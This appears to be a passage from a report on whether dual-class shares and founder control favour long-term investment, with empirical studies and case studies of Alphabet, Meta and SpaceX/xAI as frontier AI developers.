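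Founders might choose extra votes at listing because they already have promising inventions. The three researchers therefore matched companies partly on patents pending at listing, as they explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation*. This accounts for inventions that were nearly finished, but not for ideas that a founder had yet to pursue. In the post, which is based on an early draft, the researchers report gains lasting about five years, so the ten-year figure is approximate.

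Baran and colleagues' result conflicts with the 2026 paper, in which the gain in citations is still growing a decade after a recapitalization. If Baran and colleagues are right, frontier AI developers are currently the kind of company that benefits, because they compete hard and depend on outside money. A developer that became comfortably profitable would fit that description less well, and the benefit would be temporary for every developer.

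Cao, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *The innovation effect of dual-class shares*, studied 362 dual-class companies using patent citations from 1976 to 2006. They found a significant effect on innovation in high-tech sectors, in industries where innovation is difficult, and at companies that faced a greater threat of takeover or relied heavily on selling new shares. Stein's theory of short-termism predicts the takeover result, and Cao and colleagues attribute the effect to protection that lets managers take a long-term view. Their data end before most of today's founder-controlled technology companies went public.

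Evidence on other takeover defences is less favourable. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post describes recent research as divided over whether they increase or reduce innovation. Baran and colleagues found in their working paper, *Dual Class Share Structure and Innovation* (2018), that insiders' extra votes did more for innovation than other forms of entrenchment. Protection from removal alone may therefore not be enough, which would fit their finding that the gains depend on who the insiders are. The holdup argument has some support from research on employment law. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian in which laws against wrongful dismissal encouraged employees' effort and innovation.

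In *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, Lel, Netter and colleagues (2021) studied changes that American stock exchanges, and eventually the Securities and Exchange Commission, made to the rules on unequal votes in the 1980s. After adjustment for risk, share prices rose on news of rules that would make dual-class shares harder to adopt and fell on news of looser rules. Investors viewed the structure favourably at research-intensive and well-governed companies, but not on average. In the long run, bans on dual-class shares led to lower research output, valuations and profitability.

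Lel and colleagues conclude that dual-class shares raise valuations and help innovation. Investors' average short-run reaction does not fit this conclusion well. They may have misjudged the long-run effects. They may also have feared that companies whose shares they already owned would take votes away from them, which would hurt them even if dual-class companies went on to invest well. The study is better evidence about research-intensive companies, where the immediate reaction and the long-run result agree, than about companies in general.

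### What patents and research budgets leave out

Patents measure part of what a company gets for its research spending. Baran and colleagues chose them because insiders can decide how much to spend on research but cannot guarantee that it will produce an invention. Kim and colleagues hold research spending constant when they estimate the effect on citations, so their result is more patent citations for a given research budget. This supports the claim that secure founders work harder, but is weaker evidence that they are willing to spend more.

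Data on research spending are patchy too. Kim and colleagues treat missing figures as zero, a common practice, so a company that does not report its research looks like one that does none. Stein's model also concerns investment that outsiders cannot see, so reported research spending is not where short-termism should be easiest to find. Extra votes could protect that hidden investment without changing the reported research budget.

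Patent data leave out inventions that a company keeps secret or gives away. Counting citations for only three years also misses inventions that take longer to prove useful, which is a weakness in a test of long-term investment. Some of the additional patents at dual-class companies that are short of finance may be a way to raise money. In their working paper, Baran and colleagues found that these companies prefer to borrow, and are more likely to issue debt after pledging their patents as collateral.

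None of these studies measures spending on safety, which could fall while everything they measure improves. If an AI developer moved $100 million of its $1 billion research budget from testing for dangerous capabilities to training a stronger model, its research spending would stay the same and it might well file more patents. If it instead delayed a release by three months to finish the tests, it would lose revenue and probably gain no patents. Even a perfect measure of profitable long-term investment would miss safety work that mainly protects people outside the company.

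## Whether dual-class control entrenches founders

A founder with secure control could run a company badly even if it produced more patents. Researchers have tested for entrenchment by examining how controlling shareholders spend company money and how often chief executives with extra votes lose their jobs.

### Pay, acquisitions and spare cash

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, studied 503 American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003. On average, insiders had 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the cash-flow rights. The researchers tested whether insiders took more for themselves at companies where the ratio of their voting share to their cash-flow share was higher. They compared companies whose ratios were one standard deviation apart, a gap of 1.5 to 2.1 depending on the test.

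The company with the higher ratio paid its chief executive about $1.05 million more a year, in a sample where pay averaged $3.5 million. An extra dollar of cash in the company was worth 8 cents less to holders of the low-vote shares, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it, though this estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Large increases in capital spending also added less to shareholder value.

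Acquisitions showed the same pattern. Buyers with a ratio one standard deviation higher had returns about one percentage point lower on their low-vote shares over the five-day announcement period. The average purchase still raised the buyer's shares by 1.4%, but a higher ratio made a negative reaction about six percentage points more likely. Among the quarter of deals that investors liked least, buyers with high ratios had a predicted 0.6% chance of withdrawing, compared with 9.3% for those with low ratios, though these figures rest on only 24 withdrawn deals.

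Higher pay is hard to mistake for patience, but persistence with an unpopular acquisition is more ambiguous.

### Why these results do not settle causation

The ratio of insiders' votes to their cash-flow rights rises when they gain votes, but also when they sell shares and keep their votes. An insider with 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights has a ratio of 1.5. Selling half of those cash-flow rights while keeping the votes doubles the ratio to 3 without giving the insider more power. Worse acquisitions at high-ratio companies may therefore come from insiders having less of their own money at risk. Adams and Ferreira raise this problem and describe the evidence as mostly correlational. Causation could also run the other way, since a founder who plans to use a company for personal ends has good reason to demand extra votes.

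Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's *Extreme Governance* (2010) found lower valuations, measured by Tobin's q, at companies where insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity by a wider margin. But family and media businesses dominated the dual-class companies of that period, and their shares could have been cheap for other reasons.

To isolate the effect of votes, Gompers and colleagues looked for traits that would lead a company to choose dual-class shares without otherwise affecting its value. One was a company name that included a person's name. Adams and Ferreira point out that such a company probably has a founder or family involved, which other research links directly to valuation. With this method, the apparent harm from insiders' votes lost almost all its statistical significance, while the apparent benefit from their cash-flow rights mostly remained. If that pattern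 is real, the companies to worry about are those whose founders keep control after selling most of their shares.

A low valuation does not mean that later investors lose money. Gompers and colleagues found no reliable difference between the returns on dual-class shares and what investors would normally expect, which suggests that buyers paid less from the start. If so, the founders who sold the shares bore the cost.

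### How valuation changes as companies age

In *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar assets and earlier profits and had listed within two years of them, then followed them from listing. At the end of the listing year, q averaged 3.20 at the dual-class companies and 2.81 at the others, a premium of about 14%. According to Adams and Ferreira, the premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh.

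Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the initial premium, which was about 0.7. This fits the view that control is most valuable when held by a founder with knowledge or ideas that others lack. It does not support giving extra votes to a corporate parent or a founder's heirs.

Over the first eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34%, while their wedge (the gap between their share of the votes and their stake) grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. This implies that their share of the votes fell only from about 59% to 57%. The discount in years seven and eight was concentrated at companies whose wedge had widened, as we would expect if dual-class control entrenches insiders.

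But companies that investors are eager to buy may get both a high price and generous terms for their founders. The premium would then reflect investors' enthusiasm, and some of the later decline could come from that enthusiasm fading. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that their results are descriptive and that demand at listing may partly explain them.

### How often chief executives lose their jobs

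If extra votes entrench founders, chief executives who hold those votes should be harder to replace. In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) tested this on 79 venture-backed companies that went public between 2002 and 2020 with high-vote shares for insiders. They matched each company with two single-class companies of similar size, age and industry, and followed the chief executives until July 2025.

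Half of the chief executives at the dual-class companies had left within 5.6 years of listing, compared with 4.4 years at the single-class companies. This gap came entirely from takeovers and other events that ended the company's independence. Such events had ended the chief executive's tenure at 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. The yearly probability that a chief executive would resign or be fired without such an event was 7.0% at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

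Adams and Ferreira found much the same in a broader sample of 466 dual-class and 2,046 single-class companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. They counted a chief executive still in office as having served at least the time observed so far, so that recent listings would not make tenures look short. They estimated how many of the first ten years after listing a chief executive could be expected to spend in office.

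| Measure | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Median years from listing to departure (Aran and colleagues) | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Yearly chance of departure, including takeovers | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Yearly chance of departure, excluding takeovers | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Expected years in office out of ten, all chief executives (Adams and Ferreira) | 6.24 | 6.53 |
| Expected years in office out of ten, founders only | 7.25 | 7.12 |
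| Average years served so far, founders of companies listed 2000–2015 | 8.28 | 6.14 |

The last row weakens the case against entrenchment. Among companies that listed by 2015, founders with dual-class shares had stayed about two years longer than founders without them. Adams and Ferreira give this little weight because the cutoff is arbitrary and excludes the years when dual-class listings became common. The group also includes only 61 dual-class founders. But the expected-years measure stops at ten years, so it would not capture protection that appears mainly after that. Only 21 dual-class founders in the sample, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, were still chief executive 11 or more years after listing.

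Cremers and colleagues report that nearly 88% of dual-class companies run by founders at listing still had the founder in a leading role eight years later, which seems to contradict the turnover findings. Aran and colleagues explain that this figure includes founders who had become chair or an ordinary director. It also counts companies that disappeared before the eighth year if the founder stayed until the end. Only 46.4% of the companies lasted eight years, so the late valuation discount is also based on the companies that survived.

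### Whether poor results still cost founders their jobs

Aran and colleagues found that chief executives at dual-class companies often left after poor share returns, not just for reasons such as retirement. Dual-class companies in the worst fifth for returns were about four times as likely as those in the best fifth to change chief executive in the following year. The researchers attribute 66% of departures at dual-class companies to poor performance, compared with 59% at single-class companies.

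That comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 46 percentage points lower at dual-class companies to 56 points higher, so extra votes could still greatly weaken the link between results and dismissal. *What's in a Vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008), which studied listings from the 1990s, found a weaker link between accounting profits and dismissal at dual-class companies. Few of those companies had founders like today's technology founders.

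Frequent removal of founders who hold extra votes would limit the damage a bad founder could do to AI safety, but it would also mean that those votes do little to protect a good founder who gives up revenue for safety. Aran and colleagues find that a yearly share return 10 percentage points lower is associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance that a founder departs the next year, whichever share structure the company has. A safety delay that cost shareholders 10% would therefore add little to a founder's risk of losing the job in any one year, with or without extra votes.

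Some founders lose the chief executive job under pressure even when they hold high-vote shares. Aran and Pollman note in *Ousted* that companies have pushed out a substantial number of founder-CEOs. When the ride-hailing company Lyft listed in 2019, its two founders had about 48% of the votes, and the Council of Institutional Investors warned that they would govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years later, an outsider replaced Logan Green, the founder who was chief executive.

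Green then became chair of the board. Aran and colleagues found that this was common among the 31 dual-class chief executives who left for reasons other than a takeover. On average, they held 36.1% of the votes when they left. Sixteen became chair, five kept another role at the company, and four later got their old job back. By July 2025, 35% were still directors or officers, compared with 11% of those who had left single-class companies. Counting departures therefore understates how long founders keep influence. A new chief executive who wants to speed up or delay a product launch may still need the consent of a founder who has left the job.

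### Founders with an outright majority

Most of the chief executives in these studies could not have blocked their own removal. In Aran and colleagues' sample, only 11 of the 79 dual-class chief executives (14%) had a majority of the votes just after listing. On average, chief executives held 25.6% of the votes, while venture capital investors together held 37%. In *Bucking the Trend*, Field and Lowry (2022) studied a wider set of listings from 1988 to 2017 and found that the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of dual-class companies. In about 22% of cases, a parent company held the high-vote shares. Intel, for example, kept almost all the votes at Mobileye, its driver-assistance subsidiary, and could replace the chief executive at any time.

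Eleven founders are too few to show whether holding a majority of the votes makes a difference. If they were followed for about 5.4 years, the average for companies in the sample, about four would depart at the ordinary rate of 7% a year. If a majority halved the risk, about two would depart, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

Aran and colleagues also tested whether chief executives with more voting power departed less often. The estimate suggested that they did, but it was not statistically significant. They note that founders who expect trouble may bargain harder for votes, which would hide some of the protection those votes provide. Departures were more common where venture capital investors held larger voting blocks, which suggests that founders often leave because someone else has enough votes to force them out.

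A founder with a majority might still leave to protect the value of their shares, or because lenders and new investors demand it. Aran and colleagues suggest that dual-class protection weakens when a company needs outside money. The average turnover figures are therefore no evidence that a majority founder of a profitable company is easy to remove.

Secure control may also change how much risk a founder takes. *Do Excess Control Rights Benefit Creditors?* (2021) finds that American dual-class companies take less operational and financial risk than similar single-class ones and borrow more cheaply. One explanation is that insiders want the company to survive so that they can keep control of it. That motive would encourage an AI developer to avoid accidents that could bankrupt it, but not to avoid harm that falls only on outsiders.

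*Dual Class Stock* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023) describes a dispute over whether dual-class shares protect founders' social commitments or let founders impose costs on the public. Some studies find that dual-class companies score lower on measures of environmental or social responsibility. Battocletti, Enriques and Romano therefore argue for limiting dual-class shares at companies that could do large-scale harm to society. Frontier AI developers would be obvious candidates for such limits.

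### Why investors accept founder control

Public investors may accept founder control because founders who can raise money privately can delay listing if their terms are refused. Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, studied nearly 6,000 American listings from 1994 to 2019. Dual-class companies under founder control grew from 3% of all listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, while other kinds of dual-class company did not become more common. Founders were more likely to secure control when private investors in their industry had more money to invest.

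Cloud computing provided a further test of the bargaining explanation. From 2006, cloud services let software companies rent computers instead of buying them, so they needed less capital. Those companies then became markedly more likely to list under founder control. Among venture-backed companies, those with more funding rounds had less founder control. Frontier AI developers need enormous amounts of capital. If the bargaining explanation is right, their founders can keep control only while investors compete to fund them.

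Field and Lowry (2022) put more weight on founders' wish to protect themselves. They found that mutual funds were less likely to support directors at newly listed dual-class companies, especially where insiders' votes far exceeded their stake. But a vote against a director shows that a fund dislikes the arrangement, which is weaker evidence than a loss of value. Field and Lowry also found that venture-backed companies were less likely to choose dual-class shares for most of the period they studied, and they think venture capitalists have strong reasons to insist on good governance. However, in Adams and Ferreira's newer data on technology companies that listed between 2013 and 2025, 38.8% of the venture-backed ones were dual-class, compared with 36.4% of the rest.

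To keep control through dual-class shares, a founder needs both the bargaining power to demand it and a reason to want it. Adams and Ferreira observe that founders could use that power to get a higher price for their shares instead. Their choice of control suggests they value it highly, but they might value it for the private benefits or because they believe they know best how to run the company.

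### Time limits on extra votes

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue for sunset clauses with a fixed time limit, because a founder's special knowledge tends to matter less as a company matures, while the costs of protecting the founder grow. Controllers who enjoy private benefits have little reason to give up their votes. In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors asked the New York Stock Exchange to require a seven-year limit for newly listed companies. Britain went further when it relaxed its ban on dual-class shares in December 2021. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon explain that only directors could hold the high-vote shares, they could use them only on certain matters, and the extra votes ended after five years.

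Many existing sunset clauses are much weaker. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had one, but most applied only if the controller transferred shares or let their stake fall below a set level. The controller can usually avoid both. Only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had moved to a single class by the end of the study. So the exact trigger matters, including for Anthropic's Class F share, which gives a company owned by seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote until its end condition is met.

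Liang, Park and Zhang (2022), in *Riding off into the Sunset*, compared sunset clauses across 2,061 companies that listed between 1996 and 2019. Dual-class companies with a sunset had higher valuations after listing than both single-class companies and dual-class companies without one. The clearest gains came from clauses that end the extra votes when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated or leaves. These clauses stop control from passing to heirs, but they do not limit how long a founder can stay in charge.

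Better companies might be more willing to accept a sunset. To address this, Liang and colleagues used companies' choice of law firm, because Silicon Valley firms tend to write sunset clauses into the charters they draft. They argue that companies do not choose lawyers for this reason. But companies that hire Silicon Valley lawyers may differ in other ways that investors value, so the method only partly solves the problem. In this test, sunsets triggered by time, incapacity or a transfer of shares all raised valuations. Companies with sunsets also produced less exploratory and lower-quality patents, which counts against the claim that sunsets preserve the benefits of long-term control.

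Critics of fixed time limits say that no single number of years suits every company. Some also warn of an end-game problem, in which controllers who know when their votes will expire take what they can before then. Another objection is that founders who expect to lose control will put less into the company from the start, as in the model by Kim and colleagues.

Aran and colleagues question the focus on sunsets because most chief executives leave long before one takes effect. Thirty-seven of their 79 dual-class companies had a time-based sunset, set on average for 9.6 years after listing, and 21 of those had replaced the chief executive before it took effect. But a founder who is no longer chief executive may still hold a large block of votes, and a sunset would reduce that block's power. Sunsets also matter most for the founders who stay, and the averages are least informative about them.

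There is little evidence from cases where companies were forced to give up dual-class shares. One such case is Belgium, where parliament abolished them in 1934. *Is There a Life-Cycle in Dual-Class Valuation?* (Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof, 2025) examines how investors reacted. Shares in companies that had adopted the structure later in life rose on the news, while shares in companies that had begun with it fell slightly. This gives some support for treating early and late founder control differently. But the law affected every company at once, which makes it hard to separate its effect from other news, and late adopters in 1930s Belgium may have little in common with ageing technology companies.

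### The verdict on value

Whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value seems to depend heavily on which companies researchers study. Smart and colleagues found that dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s traded at a discount from the first day, while Cremers and colleagues found an initial premium in their matched pairs. The 1990s companies included many subsidiaries listed by a parent company and few founder-led technology companies.

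The effects of dual-class shares are also hard to separate from those of family control. *Dual Class Shares: Do Investors Suffer?* (Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues, 2023) found that founding families held the high-vote shares at 89% of large and mid-sized American dual-class companies between 2001 and 2017. Outside investors in these companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more a year than investors in single-class companies without a controlling family. The paper interprets the extra return as compensation for the risk that the family will exploit its position, but unexpectedly good management by the families could also have produced it.

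Adams and Ferreira reviewed this research in 2008 and judged it inconclusive. In September 2026, they still found the evidence on company value inconclusive. They suggest that researchers have focused too much on how long founders stay and too little on what founders do with their power, since a chief executive can greatly affect a company without staying unusually long.

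## What founders used control for at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and SpaceX all develop frontier AI models under founders who can outvote all other shareholders. None has a mission lock. Few of the founders in the statistical studies held a majority of the votes, so these three companies are better evidence of what founders do with majority control.

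| Company | Founders in control | Share of votes | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | 9–12% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 61% | about 13% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% | about 42% |

Alphabet's voting figures come from its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The equity range is an estimate based on the 5.4 billion non-voting shares in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) and Brin's 360 million of them, listed in FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). Brin owns about 6% of the company. Page owns at least 3%, or about 6% if he has kept one non-voting share for each voting share. Meta's ten-vote class has 60.9% of the votes and 13.5% of the equity, based on the share counts in its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Zuckerberg owns nearly all of that class, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Musk's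 voting figure comes from SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, and his equity figure comes from Adams and Ferreira.

### Alphabet

When Google listed in 2004, Page and Brin wrote a letter to investors describing a corporate structure "designed for stability over long time horizons". Alphabet's board still quotes that phrase when it defends the founders' extra votes. Page and Brin promised to fund risky projects, such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. They also wrote that Google would do good for the world even if it had to give up some short-term gains, though this statement created no legal duty.

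Google's founders kept their promise about risky projects. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and the resulting business, Waymo, was still losing money more than fifteen years later. Alphabet reports Waymo and its other long-range ventures together as "Other Bets", which lost about $17 billion from 2021 to 2024. But the 2024 loss of $4.4 billion was about 4% of Alphabet's operating profit, and a company that profitable could probably have afforded it under any share structure.

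In November 2022 the hedge fund TCI, an Alphabet investor, wrote to the company asking it to cut staff and reduce its losses on Waymo. Two months later Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts, but the loss at Other Bets, the segment that includes Waymo, fell only slightly, from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $4.1 billion in 2023. Most large technology companies were cutting costs that winter, so TCI's letter may have made little difference.

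Page and Brin's votes had a more obvious effect on the share structure. When a company pays staff or buys other businesses with voting shares, it dilutes its founders' control. Google avoided this by creating a non-voting class, which it proposed in 2012 and issued in 2014. According to shareholders who want equal voting, the plan passed mainly because of insiders' ten-vote shares, over the opposition of other investors. Those shareholders' 2025 proposal for one vote per share failed, although they estimate that 98% of unaffiliated votes backed it.

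Non-voting stock also weakens a check on founders. In Chemmanur and Jiao's model, a founder whose first project failed has to give up the extra votes to raise more money. When Alphabet sold both voting and non-voting shares in 2026, it told buyers that its ten-vote class would have 58.83% of the votes afterwards (Alphabet, 2026), compared with about 58.9% before.

Alphabet's proxy statement shows little sign of ordinary self-dealing. Page and Brin each take a salary of $1, and two deals with businesses linked to them involved trivial sums for Alphabet. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, Alphabet paid about $1.6 million for hangar space to a company that Page and Brin own with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive. Alphabet also charged an airship business linked to Brin $8.4 million for space at another airfield.

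DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, is a closer parallel to mission-locked AI companies. Google supported it through years of losses, including about £477 million in 2019, and wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. But DeepMind's leaders wanted a separate legal structure with its own mission. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for more independence, including a structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. In 2023, as OpenAI's ChatGPT drew users, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

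Google therefore funded DeepMind's research patiently but would not give up control over the results. Page and Brin had left their executive jobs in 2019, and Sundar Pichai was running Alphabet, but the founders still had enough votes to choose its directors. An independent DeepMind might have been freer to delay a release, but it would also have needed money, and Google would have had less reason to provide it.

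Brin later returned to work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In a February 2025 memo to staff, he wrote that the final race to artificial general intelligence was under way, recommended 60-hour weeks and complained that Google's products had too many filters. In the same month, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, even though its founders still controlled the company.

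### Meta

When Facebook listed in 2012, Zuckerberg told investors that the company made money to build better services, not the other way round. In October 2021 he renamed it Meta to signal its focus on the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds. He warned that Reality Labs, its virtual- and augmented-reality division, would reduce that year's operating profit by about $10 billion.

| Year | Reality Labs operating loss | Meta's total capital spending |
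|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 billion | $16 billion |
| 2020 | $6.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 2021 | $10.2 billion | $19 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion | $32 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion | $28 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $39 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | $72 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $18–19 billion | $135–145 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $15 billion | |

The past figures are from Meta's annual results. The forecasts, which Meta gave in October 2026, are from Yang (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*.

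Meta's Reality Labs lost about $88 billion from 2019 to 2025. With a 13.5% stake, Zuckerberg would have borne about $12 billion of that and other shareholders about $76 billion. The 2024 loss equaled about a quarter of Meta's operating profit, a far heavier burden than Other Bets placed on Alphabet.

Investors lost patience with Meta in 2022. By 24 October, its shares had fallen by more than 60% since the start of the year, and Zuckerberg's wealth had dropped by over $70 billion since the company renamed itself Meta (Botros, 2022). That day Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and the board. He wrote that Meta had "drifted into the land of excess" (quoted in Fox Business, *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*).

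Two days after Altimeter's open letter, Meta forecast higher spending and larger Reality Labs losses for 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter the following day. Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts, about 13% of the workforce, on 9 November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023. Newsio's *Meta shareholder writes critical open letter* (2022) and Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022) list Altimeter's demands.

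| What Altimeter asked for | What Meta did in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Ended the year with 22% fewer employees |
| Cut capital spending by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion a year | Spent $28 billion, down from $32 billion |
| Limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year | Lost $16.1 billion on Reality Labs, up from $13.7 billion |

Zuckerberg gave investors most of what they wanted on staffing and some of what they wanted on capital spending, but he did not give way on Reality Labs. Altimeter owned 0.1% of Meta and could not remove him, so any pressure he felt must have come through the share price.

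He may also have decided for himself that Meta had hired too many people. Fortune (2022) reported that the technology investor Kevin Landis thought Meta had knowingly been wasteful but had been right to compete for talent. Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder has a majority of the votes, also cut thousands of jobs that winter. In either case, investors seem to have accepted Reality Labs' losses once Meta had cut costs elsewhere. The shares nearly tripled in 2023 while the division's losses grew.

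Meta's AI spending met similar resistance at first. The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* reports that Meta's share price fell in October 2025. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* attributed investors' doubts partly to money Meta had already misspent on Reality Labs. Zuckerberg went ahead anyway. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 nearly doubled from a year earlier, to $34.9 billion. The company spent $2.1 billion more cash that quarter than its operations brought in.

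This time investors were pleased, and the shares rose by 5%, according to Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026). Revenue had grown by 26%. Meta (2026) reported a 37% fall in operating profit, but a $9.9 billion legal charge accounted for the entire fall. Investors had a better opinion of the project than in 2022, though Zuckerberg's voting power had hardly changed. Microsoft and Amazon have also spent heavily on AI data centres, so Meta probably didn't need founder control for its AI spending. Founder control was much more important for virtual reality, which few investors wanted.

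The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly all American states, lost a $25 billion ruling in New Mexico and expects further trials involving young users. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), a shareholder that wants equal voting at Meta, argues that Zuckerberg's control has insulated management from accountability and allowed repeated governance failures. A company without a controlling founder might have behaved no better, since its shareholders would have profited from the same products. But governments and courts imposed these costs, and Zuckerberg's votes gave him no protection from them.

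Lawsuits have also limited what Zuckerberg could do with his votes. In 2016 Facebook proposed a class of non-voting shares that would have let him give away most of his stake while keeping control. Other shareholders could not outvote him, so some sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 just before trial. The Straits Times reports that Meta is again planning non-voting stock, to raise cash and protect his control.

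### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, has owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, since February 2026. SpaceX tells investors that its mission is to make life multiplanetary and that they should expect no dividends in the foreseeable future.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue when SpaceX took it on, and regulators were examining it after its chatbot spread sexualised images. SpaceX's accounts, which treat the companies as if they had already been combined, show a $6.4 billion operating loss on AI in 2025 and a $4.4 billion profit from the segment that includes its Starlink satellite internet service. AI accounted for $12.7 billion of the year's $20.7 billion in capital spending, and its share rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026.

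Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so he had a conflict of interest over the terms of their merger. Delaware courts often examine the process and price of such a deal. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) explains that a controlling shareholder is better protected in Nevada, where xAI was incorporated, because plaintiffs there must plausibly allege knowing misconduct, not just unfair dealing.

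Musk's control of SpaceX is unusually hard to end. Holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect 51% of the directors by themselves, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chair or chief executive. They keep the right to elect those directors as long as a single Class B share exists.

About 1.3 billion of Musk's Class B shares are a conditional award. To keep 1 billion of them, he must meet targets for SpaceX's market value and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least one million people. The rest depend on market value and on data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which carry about 20% of the company's votes.

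Musk's 1.3 billion conditional shares could also keep him in charge if he sold his other shares. When he sells a Class B share, it generally turns into an ordinary one, so the class shrinks. Other people held only about 0.5 billion Class B shares at the listing. Musk could therefore sell every share he owns outright and still choose most of the board with the conditional ones, as long as he had not forfeited them. For now, he has much more at stake than Zuckerberg does at Meta, and bears about 42 cents of every dollar SpaceX loses.

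SpaceX also limits what other shareholders can do:

- To sue directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must together own 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price.
- To put most proposals to a vote, they must own 3% for at least six months and solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Everyone other than Musk has less than 18%, so they would have to solicit Musk.
- They cannot bring class actions or have a jury trial. Disputes go to a Texas business court, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer a case there.

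Before the listing, overseers of large investment funds objected in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that mandatory arbitration would remove "the lawsuit structure essential to remedying widespread harms". Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) describes the final rules as among the most comprehensive of any major listing. Ervine (2026) points out in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* that Musk also has no duty to offer SpaceX certain business opportunities that come to him. He could pursue them through another of his companies.

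Because few shareholders could sue, these limits would protect a founder who gave up profit for safety, but also one who neglected safety. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, pension funds sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. The case ended in 2021 with a $237.5 million settlement and changes to Boeing's governance. Shareholders would need $53 billion of SpaceX stock to bring a similar case.

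xAI once had a stated duty to the public. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, committed to "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required an outside assessment of that commitment each year and a public report. xAI dropped the status in May 2024. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its own founding mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, xAI no longer had the same social and environmental obligations. A public purpose offers little protection if the person it is supposed to bind can remove it.

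### Which projects founders protected

At all three companies, founders with secure control kept funding projects they believed in despite large losses. Zuckerberg did so even as Meta's share price collapsed, when another chief executive might have lost the job. But his control did not protect everything at Meta equally, and he cut staff and delayed some capital spending to reassure investors.

An AI safety team may survive years of investor complaints, as Reality Labs did, if the founder considers its work essential. Otherwise it is an ordinary cost. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products, even though the company's share price was recovering strongly. None of the three companies reports AI safety spending separately in its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the founders have protected.

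Even a founder who takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously may decide to build it. Musk has warned about advanced AI for more than a decade. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the same month he incorporated xAI to build such models. He may have believed the world would be safer if he competed to build them, and founder control lets him act on that belief whether or not it is correct.

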